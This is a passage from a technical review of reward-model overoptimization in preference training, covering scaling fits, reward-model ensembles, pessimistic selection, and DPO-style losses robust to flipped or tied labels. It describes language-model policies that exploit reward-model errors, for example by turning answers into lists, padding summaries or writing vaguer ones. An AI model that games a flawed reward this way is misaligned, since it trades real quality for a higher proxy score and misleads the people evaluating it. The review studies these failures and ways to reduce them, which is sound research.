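Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one and tested it with newer models. Their argument treats the quality of each answer as an independent normal draw with standard deviation s. A dataset of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers and reveals nothing about any other. If a share p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the policy can choose from about 2pM relevant answers that it knows something about. The best of n normal draws is at most about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, so

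$$\text{gain}\;\le\; s\,\sqrt{2\min\{\mathrm{KL},\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Optimizing harder therefore stops helping once the KL divergence reaches roughly the logarithm of the amount of relevant data. The bound levels off at that point and doesn't explain why quality falls afterwards.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 comparisons, on which they trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each proxy then ranked up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, the highest gold score reached at any list length grew linearly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. This fit explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a linear fit to M. According to the √log M fit, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons came by about 10,300.

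The exact formula is less certain than these figures suggest. For the smallest proxy, log M explained 99.0% and was statistically indistinguishable from √log M, although √log M did significantly better for the two larger proxies. The number of prompts and training steps also grew with the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues added data one prompt at a time, with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest run used two prompts and one training step, while the largest used 1,000 prompts and 500 steps. Part of the benefit may therefore come from more varied prompts or longer training. Gao and colleagues had tested the number of steps separately and found that four passes over the same comparisons were no better than one, while four times as many comparisons were much better.

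In a second set of runs, Aouad and colleagues introduced random labelling errors by drawing labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them. The peak gain still grew roughly with √log M, though the fit was slightly looser.

### DPO without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with offline DPO, even though it trains directly on labelled pairs and has no separate reward model whose mistakes the policy could exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, each at seven strengths of the KL penalty. In place of a gold model, they used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

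Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models performed best after only a quarter of the data. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately. The largest model trained with IPO, which pushes the gap between the two implicit scores toward a fixed target instead of widening it indefinitely, showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, so we can infer little about the mechanism from the fit.

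These experiments also showed likelihood displacement, in which the chosen answers become less probable during training. Win rates improved at first while this happened, and worsened only later. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that some loss of probability is a normal part of successful DPO training. For DPO and SLiC, they also found almost no relation between how accurately a policy's implicit scores ordered pairs of answers and how good the policy's own answers were, so a developer can't use that accuracy to decide when to stop training.

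They attribute this to the fixed set of pairs, which constrains the policy on only a tiny share of the answers it could write, so probability can drift to answers that no pair covers. Online training should reduce this problem, but it needs a reward model to label the new pairs, which brings back the errors that Gao and colleagues studied.

### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, combining their scores should make it harder for an overrated answer to win. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores r₁, …, r_m from m reward models:

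$$\text{mean}(r_i),\qquad \min(r_i),\qquad \text{mean}(r_i)-\lambda\,\text{var}(r_i).$$

Suppose four of five reward models score an answer 1 and the fifth scores it 8, while all five score a rival about 2. The overrated answer wins if answers are ranked by mean score (2.4 against about 2) but loses if they are ranked by minimum score (1 against about 2). With the variance penalty at λ = 0.5, its score is −1.5, so it loses again.

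Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and a policy with 1.4 billion. Each ensemble had five copies of one proxy, trained on the same data from different random starting points. Human annotators often disagree on about a quarter of labels, so the researchers ran every comparison both with clean labels and with 25% of the labels flipped. The main results below are for proxies with 44 million parameters.

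- In best-of-K selection with K up to 12,500, ensembles beat the average single proxy by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with flipped ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization. The mean did, when labels were noisy.
- In training with PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but did not remove it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 removed it at no noticeable cost. A single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2, which cost a good deal of quality.

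Disagreement among the proxies helps explain the difference between the methods. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but by about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean had evidently moved toward answers that some proxies overrated.

Scoring with five reward models takes five times as much compute as scoring with one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced this by putting three output layers on one shared network. Ordinary PPO against a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy reproduced the rise and fall in true quality, and the effect was smaller with the three-headed model. Banerjee and colleagues multiply the KL penalty on each answer by the variance of its scores across their ten-layer ensemble. In the exact solution this divides the score by the variance,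 so an uncertain score has little effect on the policy, whether it is high or low. The penalty of Coste and colleagues instead lowers the scores of uncertain answers, which makes the policy less likely to produce them.

#### When all the reward models are wrong together

None of these formulas can correct an error that every member of the ensemble makes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) examined how often that happens, using human preference data instead of labels from a gold model. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

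The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs, with standard deviations of about one percentage point or less. Yet two reward models with different pretraining picked different winners from the same 16 answers more than half of the time. Some of these disagreements must have been near-ties. But reward models with different pretraining also scored the winners much lower than the model that had picked them did, which suggests that many answers won because of one model's errors. Reward models that shared their pretraining overrated one another's winners.

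Ensembles whose members had different pretraining therefore worked better. For Reddit posts, summaries selected using the largest reward models beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time with a single model, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with five that had different pretraining. In reinforcement learning against a single reward model, a larger evaluator's score often fell as training continued. It fell least often with the ensembles that had different pretraining.

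Even those ensembles did not prevent some faults, which all five members scored as improvements. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. When Eisenstein and colleagues rewarded factual accuracy instead, summaries became short and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

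This conflicts with Coste and colleagues' statement that the conservative methods practically eliminate overoptimization in best-of-K selection, possibly because the two studies were designed differently. Coste and colleagues added label errors at random, and separately trained reward models are likely to fit random errors differently. Human preference data, however, contains consistent biases, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, that every reward model trained on it can learn.

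Taking the minimum can also fail because separately trained reward models don't share a zero point. If one member scores everything 5 points lower than the others, the minimum always comes from that member, and the ensemble is no better than a single model. To keep the members comparable, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero.

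### Marking down unusual answers

Another remedy, used by Yu and colleagues, needs only one reward model. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the policy. The network's error is small on familiar kinds of answer and large on unfamiliar ones. They base an uncertainty estimate on this error and subtract it from each answer's score.

They tested this method with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the policy and the open reward model OASST, on problems whose answers can be checked. They trained the small network only on prompts from GSM8K, not on any from the other two test sets. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best list length and at K = 512.

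| Selection by | GSM8K, best / K = 512 | MATH-500, best / K = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best / K = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Pessimism only | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |
| Both combined | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

Pessimism nearly removed the decline on GSM8K and reduced it elsewhere. But on MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, choosing answers only by how ordinary they looked worked better than also using the reward model's score. The reward model was contributing mostly errors there, and at K = 512 on BigBench-Hard it picked a correct answer only 1.7% of the time. The gains on those two test sets therefore reflect how badly this reward model ranked the answers as much as how well pessimism works. The benefit should be smaller with a reward model that is good at the task.

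On GSM8K at K = 512, the best accuracy was 81.0% when the small network predicted the reward model's features and 74.9% when it predicted the output of a random network.

Pessimistic selection still returns a winner when every candidate is bad. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let labellers reject all the answers to a prompt, and used those rejections to train a reward model whose zero point separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. With ordinary selection, the number of unacceptable winners more than doubled as K rose from 1 to 32, because a longer list contains more bad answers that might score well. A calibrated threshold reduced the number of unacceptable winners by 70%, partly by returning no answer for some prompts. An online loop would do the equivalent by dropping prompts on which no candidate passes the threshold.

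### From simulated judges to real training

A gold reward model is also learned, so any fault it shares with the proxy counts as true quality. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which was high in their study because the gold model and the proxies all came from the GPT-3 family. To measure the effect, Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated the same policies with both a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the proxies and a language model that was not trained on that data. Further training made the policy worse in more cases according to the language model than according to the reward model. Simulations with a closely related gold model therefore probably understate overoptimization.

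The small size of the proxies could also exaggerate the effect. Most were far smaller than their gold models, and some had only a few million parameters. A developer's reward model is usually much larger and may fail later.

Yu and colleagues, however, found the same rise and fall when they counted correct answers, so the basic pattern doesn't depend on a learned judge. By contrast, Banerjee and colleagues relied on a language model in some of their later experiments, where it gave each answer a range of scores. They took the middle of the range as true quality and drew the noisy reward at random from within it. Because the errors are random by construction, the simulation can't test how a method handles systematic bias.

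The larger difficulty for candidate expansion is that much of this evidence comes from selecting answers, not from training on the selected ones. Selection can only return answers that the starting policy would already write, whereas training carries systematic errors into the next round's answers. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the minimum and the variance penalty stopped overoptimization in selection from as many as 12,500 answers, but not in PPO training without a KL penalty.

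The pessimism that Yu and colleagues tested could weaken in a loop for a similar reason. Their small network learns what is ordinary for the starting policy. If developers left the network unchanged, it would penalise good and bad departures from that policy alike, much as a KL penalty does. If they retrained it each round on the new policy's answers, it would start to treat faults that had become common as ordinary.

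The PPO experiments are the closest of these simulations to an online loop because they train on the policy's own fresh answers, but they kept the reward model frozen and used its scores directly. In the best-of-K curves, the list length K alone determines the total strength of selection, which in an online loop also depends on the number of rounds, the learning rate and the KL penalty. A curve that peaks at K = 1,000 doesn't mean that training with lists of 1,000 is safe.

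## Training on deliberately corrupted rankings

Researchers can use a gold reward model to find a proxy's mistakes, but not to control which mistakes it makes. To get that control, they take preference data they trust, reverse a known share of the labels, train on the result, and test against unaltered labels. In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) cite estimates that 20–40% of real preference labels are noisy, and they added up to 40% artificial noise in their own experiments.

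### What random flips do to DPO

Most of this research assumes that chance reverses each label with the same probability ε, below one half, whatever the two answers are like. Let m be the *implicit margin*, the chosen answer's implicit score minus the rejected answer's. It is positive when the policy agrees with the label. The DPO loss is L(m) = −log σ(m), and the loss for the reversed label is

$$L(-m)=L(m)+m.$$

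Suppose a judge prefers one answer to another 90% of the time, and random noise then flips 20% of the labels. The dataset will record that preference only 74% of the time. Liang and colleagues prove that the best DPO policy matches this lower figure, so its margin is 1.05 instead of 2.20. With unlimited data, random flips therefore make DPO less confident but do not reverse any preference.

Real datasets are finite, and a policy can fit individual wrong labels. Liang and colleagues cite a finding that 10% more noise can cut DPO's win rate by 30%. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li analyse training that stops after a limited number of steps, as real training does, and describe how performance on new data declines as noise increases.

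### Losses for flipped pairs

Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed *conservative DPO* (cDPO) in a 2023 note. It applies label smoothing, an older technique that treats each label as probably right instead of certainly right:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,L(m)+\varepsilon\,L(-m)=L(m)+\varepsilon m.$$

The extra term penalises a large margin. If a pair's label never changes, ordinary DPO widens the margin indefinitely, while cDPO stops widening it at log((1−ε)/ε), which is about 2.2 when ε is 0.1.

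Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, object that cDPO doesn't undo the flips. In the example above, flips had already lowered a 90% preference to 74%, and smoothing with ε = 0.2 lowers it again, to 64%. Their own loss, *robust DPO* (rDPO), subtracts the reversed-label term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(m)-\varepsilon\,L(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}=L(m)-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m.$$

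Averaged over random flips, the rDPO loss equals the DPO loss on the correct labels. At the start of training, for example, DPO pushes the two answers apart with a weight of 0.5. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the average weight in the right direction falls to 0.25. With ε = 0.25, rDPO doubles the weight on each pair to 1, which restores the average to 0.5.

The correction also amplifies the wrong labels, so it needs more data. For log-linear policies, in which only the weights on fixed features of the text can change, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to 1/(1−2ε). To keep the bound as tight as with clean labels, a developer would need 4 times as many pairs when 25% are wrong and 25 times as many when 40% are. The developer must also know the flip rate ε, which the researchers suggest choosing by cross-validation. In their experiments on film-review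 sentiment and on helpful and harmless dialogue, rDPO performed better than DPO and cDPO when labels were artificially flipped.

A third kind of loss needs no estimate of ε. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use losses for which ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) is a constant C. One example is the sigmoid loss, ℓ(m) = σ(−m). Its average under random flips is

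$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)=(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)+\varepsilon C,$$

so flips rescale the loss and add a constant, and the same policy minimises it as before. The table compares how strongly each loss pushes the chosen answer above the rejected one, calculated for ε = 0.1.

| Loss | Formula | Policy disagrees with label (m = −2) | Undecided (m = 0) | Policy agrees (m = 2) |
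|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | L(m) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| cDPO | L(m) + εm | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| rDPO | L(m) − εm/(1−2ε) | 1.01 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Sigmoid loss | σ(−m) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Of the four, only the sigmoid loss gives little weight to a label that the policy strongly contradicts. This limits the damage from wrong labels but also makes the policy slow to correct its confident mistakes. Liang and colleagues make a similar tradeoff by reducing the weight of such pairs and periodically discarding those with the highest loss. They report that the win rate fell by no more than 4% with 40% artificial noise. In an online loop, however, a high loss can also mean that the reward model is right and the policy is wrong.

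#### Flips that depend on the answers

Nishimori and colleagues let the flip rate depend on whether the better answer comes first or second, as long as both rates are below one half. They treat these errors as equivalent to random flips at the average rate, which holds only if the two groups of pairs are otherwise alike.

Suppose the longer answer is always in the first position, and a judge never errs when that answer is better but wrongly picks it 40% of the time when it is worse. If an error-free judge would prefer the longer answer in a given pair 30% of the time, this judge would pick it 58% of the time, because it flips 40% of the other 70% of labels. A model trained with DPO or the symmetric losses would then learn the wrong order, even with unlimited data.

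A frozen reward model ranks a given pair the same way every time, so its errors can cancel only across different pairs, and only if it doesn't make the same mistake on similar answers. rDPO is the most vulnerable to these repeated mistakes because it keeps pushing a pair apart with a weight of at least ε/(1−2ε), however wide the margin becomes.

The flip rate also varies from pair to pair. In the normal-noise model, it is far higher for answers next to each other in the ranking than for the best and worst answers, so a single ε can't suit both kinds of pair.

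### Adding a tie as a third outcome

When two answers are about equally good, neither order is correct. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the Bradley–Terry model in DPO with two existing models that give ties their own probability.

The Rao–Kupper model, from 1967, assumes that a judge can't perceive differences below some threshold α. The Davidson model, from 1970, makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. The size of ν sets how common ties are. With m now the first answer's implicit score minus the second's, the probabilities are:

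$$\text{Rao–Kupper:}\quad P(\text{win})=\sigma(m-\alpha),\qquad P(\text{tie})=(e^{2\alpha}-1)\,\sigma(m-\alpha)\,\sigma(-m-\alpha)$$

$$\text{Davidson:}\quad P(\text{win})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}+2\nu e^{-m/2}},\qquad P(\text{tie})=2\nu e^{-m/2}\,P(\text{win})$$

Chen and colleagues set α to log 3 and ν to 1, so that equally good answers tie half the time. The loss is the negative log probability of the recorded outcome. For a pair recorded as a tie, this loss pulls m toward zero. A tied pair therefore has no effect at the start of training, when m is already zero, whereas ordinary DPO would push its two answers apart with a weight of 0.5.

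In Chen and colleagues' translation experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them against a reference translation. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For Chinese to English, this gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind. For a summarisation task, they first trained a model with DPO and used its implicit scores to find the closest pair for each prompt. Those pairs made up 15.3% of the data.

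Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO's training data, with the slightly higher-scoring answer as the winner, made its results worse at nearly every KL divergence. The best systems in all three tests had trained only on clear pairs. With either tie-aware loss, adding the tied pairs did not lower performance, and the policy stayed closer to the reference model. Since these losses mostly just made ties harmless, dropping near-ties, as *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* did, is a simpler way to achieve much the same result.

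Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, were more positive about learning from ties. They used a Rao–Kupper-type loss with α = 0.5 to train models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public set of answers scored by GPT-4. Between 0% and 30% of the pairs had equal scores. These models identified the better answer in new pairs more accurately than models trained with DPO, even when the training data contained no ties. Without ties, the loss differs from DPO only in requiring a margin larger by α, so learning from ties can't explain all of the improvement.

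They also found a pair in a widely used version of UltraFeedback where one answer was labelled as preferred although both scored 8.5. Sorting answers by their reward-model scores produces such labels. To use a tie-aware loss online, a developer would have to choose how small a score gap counts as a tie, which requires some idea of the reward model's error.

### A list loss that allows for wrong rankings

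All of these losses work on pairs. Wu and colleagues built theirs for whole rankings, starting from the Plackett–Luce loss. They assume that the observed ranking of a candidate list is wrong with a probability of at most ρ (unrelated to the correlation ρ in the normal-noise model). They make no assumption about what the correct ranking would then be, so they prepare for the one with the highest loss:

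$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rob}}=(1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}(\text{observed ranking})+\rho\,\max_{\text{all rankings}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}.$$

That worst ranking always lists the candidates from the lowest implicit score to the highest, so a single sort finds it without a search through the possible orders, of which there are about 21 trillion for 16 candidates.

The proof compares neighbours. The Plackett–Luce loss can be written as

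$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K} g_i+\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\sum_{j=i}^{K}e^{g_j},$$

where g₁ is the implicit score of the candidate in first place, and so on. The first sum is the same for every order. Now take two neighbours with scores a and b, where a is higher and comes first, and swap them. The only term that changes is the one that starts at the second of the two places. It goes from log(eᵇ + R) to log(eᵃ + R), where R is the total for all later candidates. The new term is larger, so moving the lower-scored candidate ahead always raises the loss. Repeating such swaps until none is left gives the ascending order.

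For example, suppose the policy gives A, B, C and D implicit scores of 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, and the reward model also ranks them A, B, C, D. The ordinary loss is 1.94. The reverse ranking, D, C, B, A, has the highest loss, 4.94. At ρ = 0.05, the robust loss is 0.95 × 1.94 + 0.05 × 4.94 = 2.09. The second term is smallest when the four scores are equal, so it discourages the policy from spreading them far apart.

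With two candidates there are only two rankings, and the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rob}}=L(m)+\rho\,\max(0,\,m).$$

If the policy's ranking matches the label, so that m is positive, the robust loss is cDPO with ε = ρ, which smooths the label. If the ranking doesn't match, the observed label is already the worst case, so the loss is ordinary DPO, without smoothing.

The added term does not reduce the weight of a wrong label that the policy contradicts. If the policy gives the better answer a lead of 2, a wrong label has a weight of 0.88, the same as in DPO. At ρ = 0.05, the weight of a correct label falls from 0.12 to 0.07. Any protection comes later in training, once the policy has begun to fit a wrong label. The term then limits the margin to log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, whereas DPO would keep widening it.

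The worst ranking also depends only on the policy's scores. It contains no information about which answers are hard for the reward model to judge, so the loss treats a near-tie in reward-model score the same as an obvious difference.

### What the convergence theorems prove

Wu and colleagues prove two results about minimising this loss, both for log-linear policies.

With fixed lists, the loss is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Gradient-based training gets within a chosen distance of the lowest possible loss, and the number of lists it needs grows with the inverse square of that distance.

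In an online loop, the policy's parameters also determine which lists it generates, and the loss is no longer convex. The theorem shows only that training approaches a stationary point, where small changes to the parameters no longer reduce the loss to first order, and this point may not be the best policy. The bound on the number of training steps grows roughly with K⁶, where K is the list length, so doubling K multiplies the bound by at least 64. Actual training may need far fewer steps because the bound covers the worst case.

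Both theorems concern the loss on the rankings that the reward model supplied. A policy can minimise that loss while learning the reward model's biases, so neither theorem shows that the policy writes better answers.

If the observed ranking is correct with a probability of at least 1 − ρ, the loss is at least as large as the average loss on the correct ranking, which limits the harm from errors. But a reward model that gets 75% of pairs right, as in the normal-noise model, misorders at least 25% of four-answer lists, so ρ would have to be at least 0.25 for this to hold. The values that worked in the experiments were much smaller, so in practice ρ is a setting to tune rather than an estimate of the error rate.

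### Near-tie swaps and top-rank errors

Wu and colleagues tested the loss on UltraFeedback, which has four scored answers per prompt. They corrupted the training rankings in two ways and left the test rankings intact.

- A *near-tie swap* exchanges the two neighbouring answers whose scores are closest.
- A top-rank error moves a lower-ranked answer into first place.

They then trained models to rank the four answers and used Kendall's tau to measure agreement with the original rankings. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

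| Training rankings | DPO on pairs | Ordinary list loss | Robust, ρ = 0.05 | Robust, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Near-tie swap in 40% of lists | 0.291 | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| Near-tie swap in every list | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Top-rank error in 40% of lists | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Top-rank error in every list | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

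Near-tie swaps did little harm. With one in every list, the model trained with the ordinary list loss ordered 66% of pairs correctly instead of 68% (tau fell from 0.362 to 0.322). Top-rank errors in 40% of lists had about the same effect as near-tie swaps in every list. With a top-rank error in every list, the model ordered 55% of pairs correctly (tau fell to 0.103), which is close to guessing.

The effects of 40% and 100% corruption differ by more than the number of errors alone would explain. At 40%, the best answer still comes first in most lists, so the correct lists outweigh the corrupted ones. At 100%, it never comes first, so the errors are no longer random and consistently train the model to prefer some other answer.

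The list loss may have done better than DPO because the order of the remaining answers is still informative. If the promoted answer is chosen at random, the ordinary list loss initially gives the four answers derivatives of −0.42, −0.19, +0.14 and +0.47, from truly best to truly worst. These are weaker than with correct rankings but in the right order. A best-vs-worst pair would never include the truly best answer, because that answer is always ranked second.

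#### How much the robust loss helped

The robust loss helped most when every list had a top-rank error, raising tau from 0.103 to 0.146. That is still far below the 0.362 the ordinary loss reached with uncorrupted rankings. The robust loss raised tau by between 0.005 and 0.008 in the other corrupted conditions, and it did slightly worse than the ordinary loss with uncorrupted rankings.

Wu and colleagues report no error bars. For the smaller Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the hit rates are multiples of 1/300, which suggests about 300 test lists. The standard error of an average tau would then be a little under 0.03. They also report this model's results with uncorrupted rankings twice. The two figures are close at ρ = 0 (0.288 and 0.291) and at ρ = 0.05 (0.276 and 0.282), but differ more at ρ = 0.10 (0.284 and 0.261). Given variation of that size, a single gain of 0.008 is weak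 evidence of improvement.

The pattern across models is more convincing. Wu and colleagues also tested two older Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. Across all four models, the robust loss at ρ = 0.05 beat the ordinary list loss in all 14 comparisons with corrupted rankings, by 0.018 on average, but did worse in all four with uncorrupted rankings. These comparisons aren't independent, because many share a model and probably the same test lists. Still, they suggest that the robust loss helps slightly when rankings are corrupted and hurts slightly when they aren't. At ρ = 0.10, it beat the ordinary loss in only five of the 14 comparisons with corrupted rankings.

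Two other robust versions of DPO, TV-DR-DPO and KLDPO, did worse than ordinary DPO when every list had a top-rank error, with tau at −0.056 and −0.016 for Qwen3-8B. Both methods guard against changes in which prompts or pairs appear by giving more weight to training examples with a high loss. When labels are wrong, those examples are often the mislabelled ones.

#### Too much robustness

Larger values of ρ were clearly harmful. The table shows tau for three of the settings in which Wu and colleagues varied ρ. Setting ρ = 0 gives an ordinary list loss.

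| ρ | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrupted | Qwen3-0.6B, near-tie swap in 40% | Qwen2.5-0.5B, top-rank error in 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.291 | 0.268 | 0.203 |
| 0.05 | 0.282 | 0.274 | 0.226 |
| 0.10 | 0.261 | 0.264 | 0.206 |
| 0.20 | 0.268 | 0.247 | 0.184 |
| 0.30 | 0.210 | 0.226 | 0.139 |
| 0.50 | 0.126 | 0.103 | 0.092 |
| 0.70 | 0.043 | 0.033 | −0.036 |
| 1.00 | −0.054 | −0.053 | −0.034 |

At ρ = 1, the loss doesn't depend on the observed ranking, so we would expect a tau near zero. But the loss becomes useless for learning a ranking well before ρ reaches 1. For a list of four, the derivatives at equal implicit scores show that once ρ exceeds about 0.59, the loss is lowest when all four scores are equal, whatever the observed ranking. With two candidates, the threshold is 0.5.

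The best value of ρ stayed at 0.05 even when 40% of the lists were corrupted, which again shows that ρ doesn't correspond to the share of wrong rankings. The worst possible ranking is much more extreme than a near-tie swap or a single promoted answer, so preparing for it 40% of the time would be far too cautious. Finding a good value requires test rankings that the developer trusts, which an online loop lacks unless people or a stronger judge provide them.

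### How artificial errors differ from a reward model's

The corrupted lists contain a plausible number of errors. Each list of four candidates has six pairwise comparisons. A near-tie swap reverses one of them, and a top-rank error reverses between one and three. In the normal-noise model, an average of 1.5 are reversed.

Near-tie swaps also occur between candidates that a reward model is most likely to misorder. The top-rank errors are less realistic at the higher rate, which puts an error in every list. Even in its weakest category, the best reward model on RewardBench 2 put a wrong answer first on only about a third of the prompts, which is closer to the condition with errors in 40% of lists. The robust loss gained most when every list had an error.

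The corruption is unrelated to the text of the answers, so it can't teach the policy to exploit a feature such as length. If a policy has already learned a real reward model's bias toward length, its scores will match the wrong ranking. The robust loss then limits the strength of that bias but doesn't correct it.

*Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) comes closer to this problem. It considers a family of plausible reward models, such as those sufficiently consistent with the preference data, and maximises the policy's improvement under the least favourable one. It therefore guards against rankings that some reasonable reward model would produce, rather than arbitrary reversals. But if every model in the family favours long answers, as in the ensembles that Eisenstein and colleagues studied, the method does not discourage such answers.

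The offline experiment also measured how well the models ranked existing answers, not how good their own answers were. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found almost no relation between the two for DPO. A drop in tau therefore shows that the model learned the wrong order, but it is weak evidence of how much worse the model's own answers would become. Wu and colleagues also trained policies online on a real reward model's rankings, which tests the loss on the reward model's own errors rather than on errors added deliberately.

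## Training runs that vary the candidates or the way they are ranked

### Two candidates or four

Wu and colleagues tested their robust loss online with two policies, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B. Each policy wrote two or four answers to each prompt, and a frozen reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, ranked them. With two answers per prompt and ρ = 0, the method is ordinary SAIL.

Eurus-RM-7B compared the trained policies' answers with the starting model's, and GPT-4 compared the policies' answers with the dataset's preferred answers.

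| K | ρ | 0.6B: average reward gain | 0.6B: reward model prefers | 0.6B: GPT-4 prefers | 8B: average reward gain | 8B: reward model prefers | 8B: GPT-4 prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 0 | 50.0% | 5.9% | 0 | 50.0% | 24.6% |
| 2 | 0 | 252.5 | 61.7% | 7.8% | 482.1 | 67.2% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 0.02 | 333.0 | 62.9% | 10.2% | 407.4 | 66.0% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 189.4 | 56.2% | 7.1% | 584.6 | 69.5% | 27.7% |
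| 4 | 0 | 261.5 | 61.7% | 5.9% | 467.0 | 65.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 0.02 | 350.1 | 64.1% | 10.5% | 426.7 | 65.2% | 24.2% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 341.3 | 61.7% | 9.4% | 610.7 | 71.9% | 28.9% |
| 4 | 0.10 | – | – | – | 484.0 | 68.4% | 25.8% |

With the ordinary loss, doubling the list from two candidates to four did not consistently help. The average reward rose slightly for the smaller policy and fell slightly for the larger one, and GPT-4 preferred fewer answers from both. The robust loss with four candidates produced the highest rewards, and Wu and colleagues conclude that robustness makes candidate expansion more reliable. But the robust loss with two candidates came close. For the larger policy, it even produced a higher share of answers that GPT-4 judged at least as good as the dataset's, 48.8% compared with 48.0%. The best ρ was 0.02 for the smaller policy and 0.05 for the larger one. With both list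 lengths, the larger policy did worse at 0.02 than at 0 or 0.05.

Most of these differences may be due to chance. All 13 of the reward model's percentages for trained policies correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 256, which suggests a test set of that size. That would give each percentage a standard error of about 3 points. For the smaller policy, the reward model preferred the best four-candidate run's answers on 164 prompts and the best two-candidate run's on 161. For the larger policy, the counts were 184 and 178. The results table gives one figure per setting, with no confidence intervals. Each run took about three hours on eight consumer graphics cards, so repeating each one several times with different random seeds would have been practical.

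Comparing runs with the same ρ avoids picking the best of several. Compared this way, using four candidates instead of two gained 0, 3 and 14 prompts for the smaller policy, and −4, −2 and 6 for the larger. Most of the total gain comes from the 14 prompts at ρ = 0.05 on the smaller policy, where the two-candidate run was the weakest of all.

A longer list may also have changed the size of the training updates. In the theoretical version of the method, the gradient for one list is

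$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{rob}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{rob}}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x).$$

The second term accounts for the policy's influence on which answers it generates. When all implicit scores are equal, the loss is log 2, or 0.69, for two candidates and log 24, or 3.18, for four. A constant loss contributes nothing to this term on average, but it adds random variation in any finite batch, more so with four candidates than with two. If the training runs followed this formula closely, that variation could have offset some of the benefit of the richer ranking.

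The results also show that a policy's ability to reproduce the reward model's ranking is a poor guide to the quality of its answers. With four candidates and ρ = 0.10, the larger policy's implicit scores agreed best with the reward model's order (Kendall's tau of 0.265), but its average reward gain was 127 lower than that of the run with ρ = 0.05, whose tau was 0.243.

### From five candidates to 400

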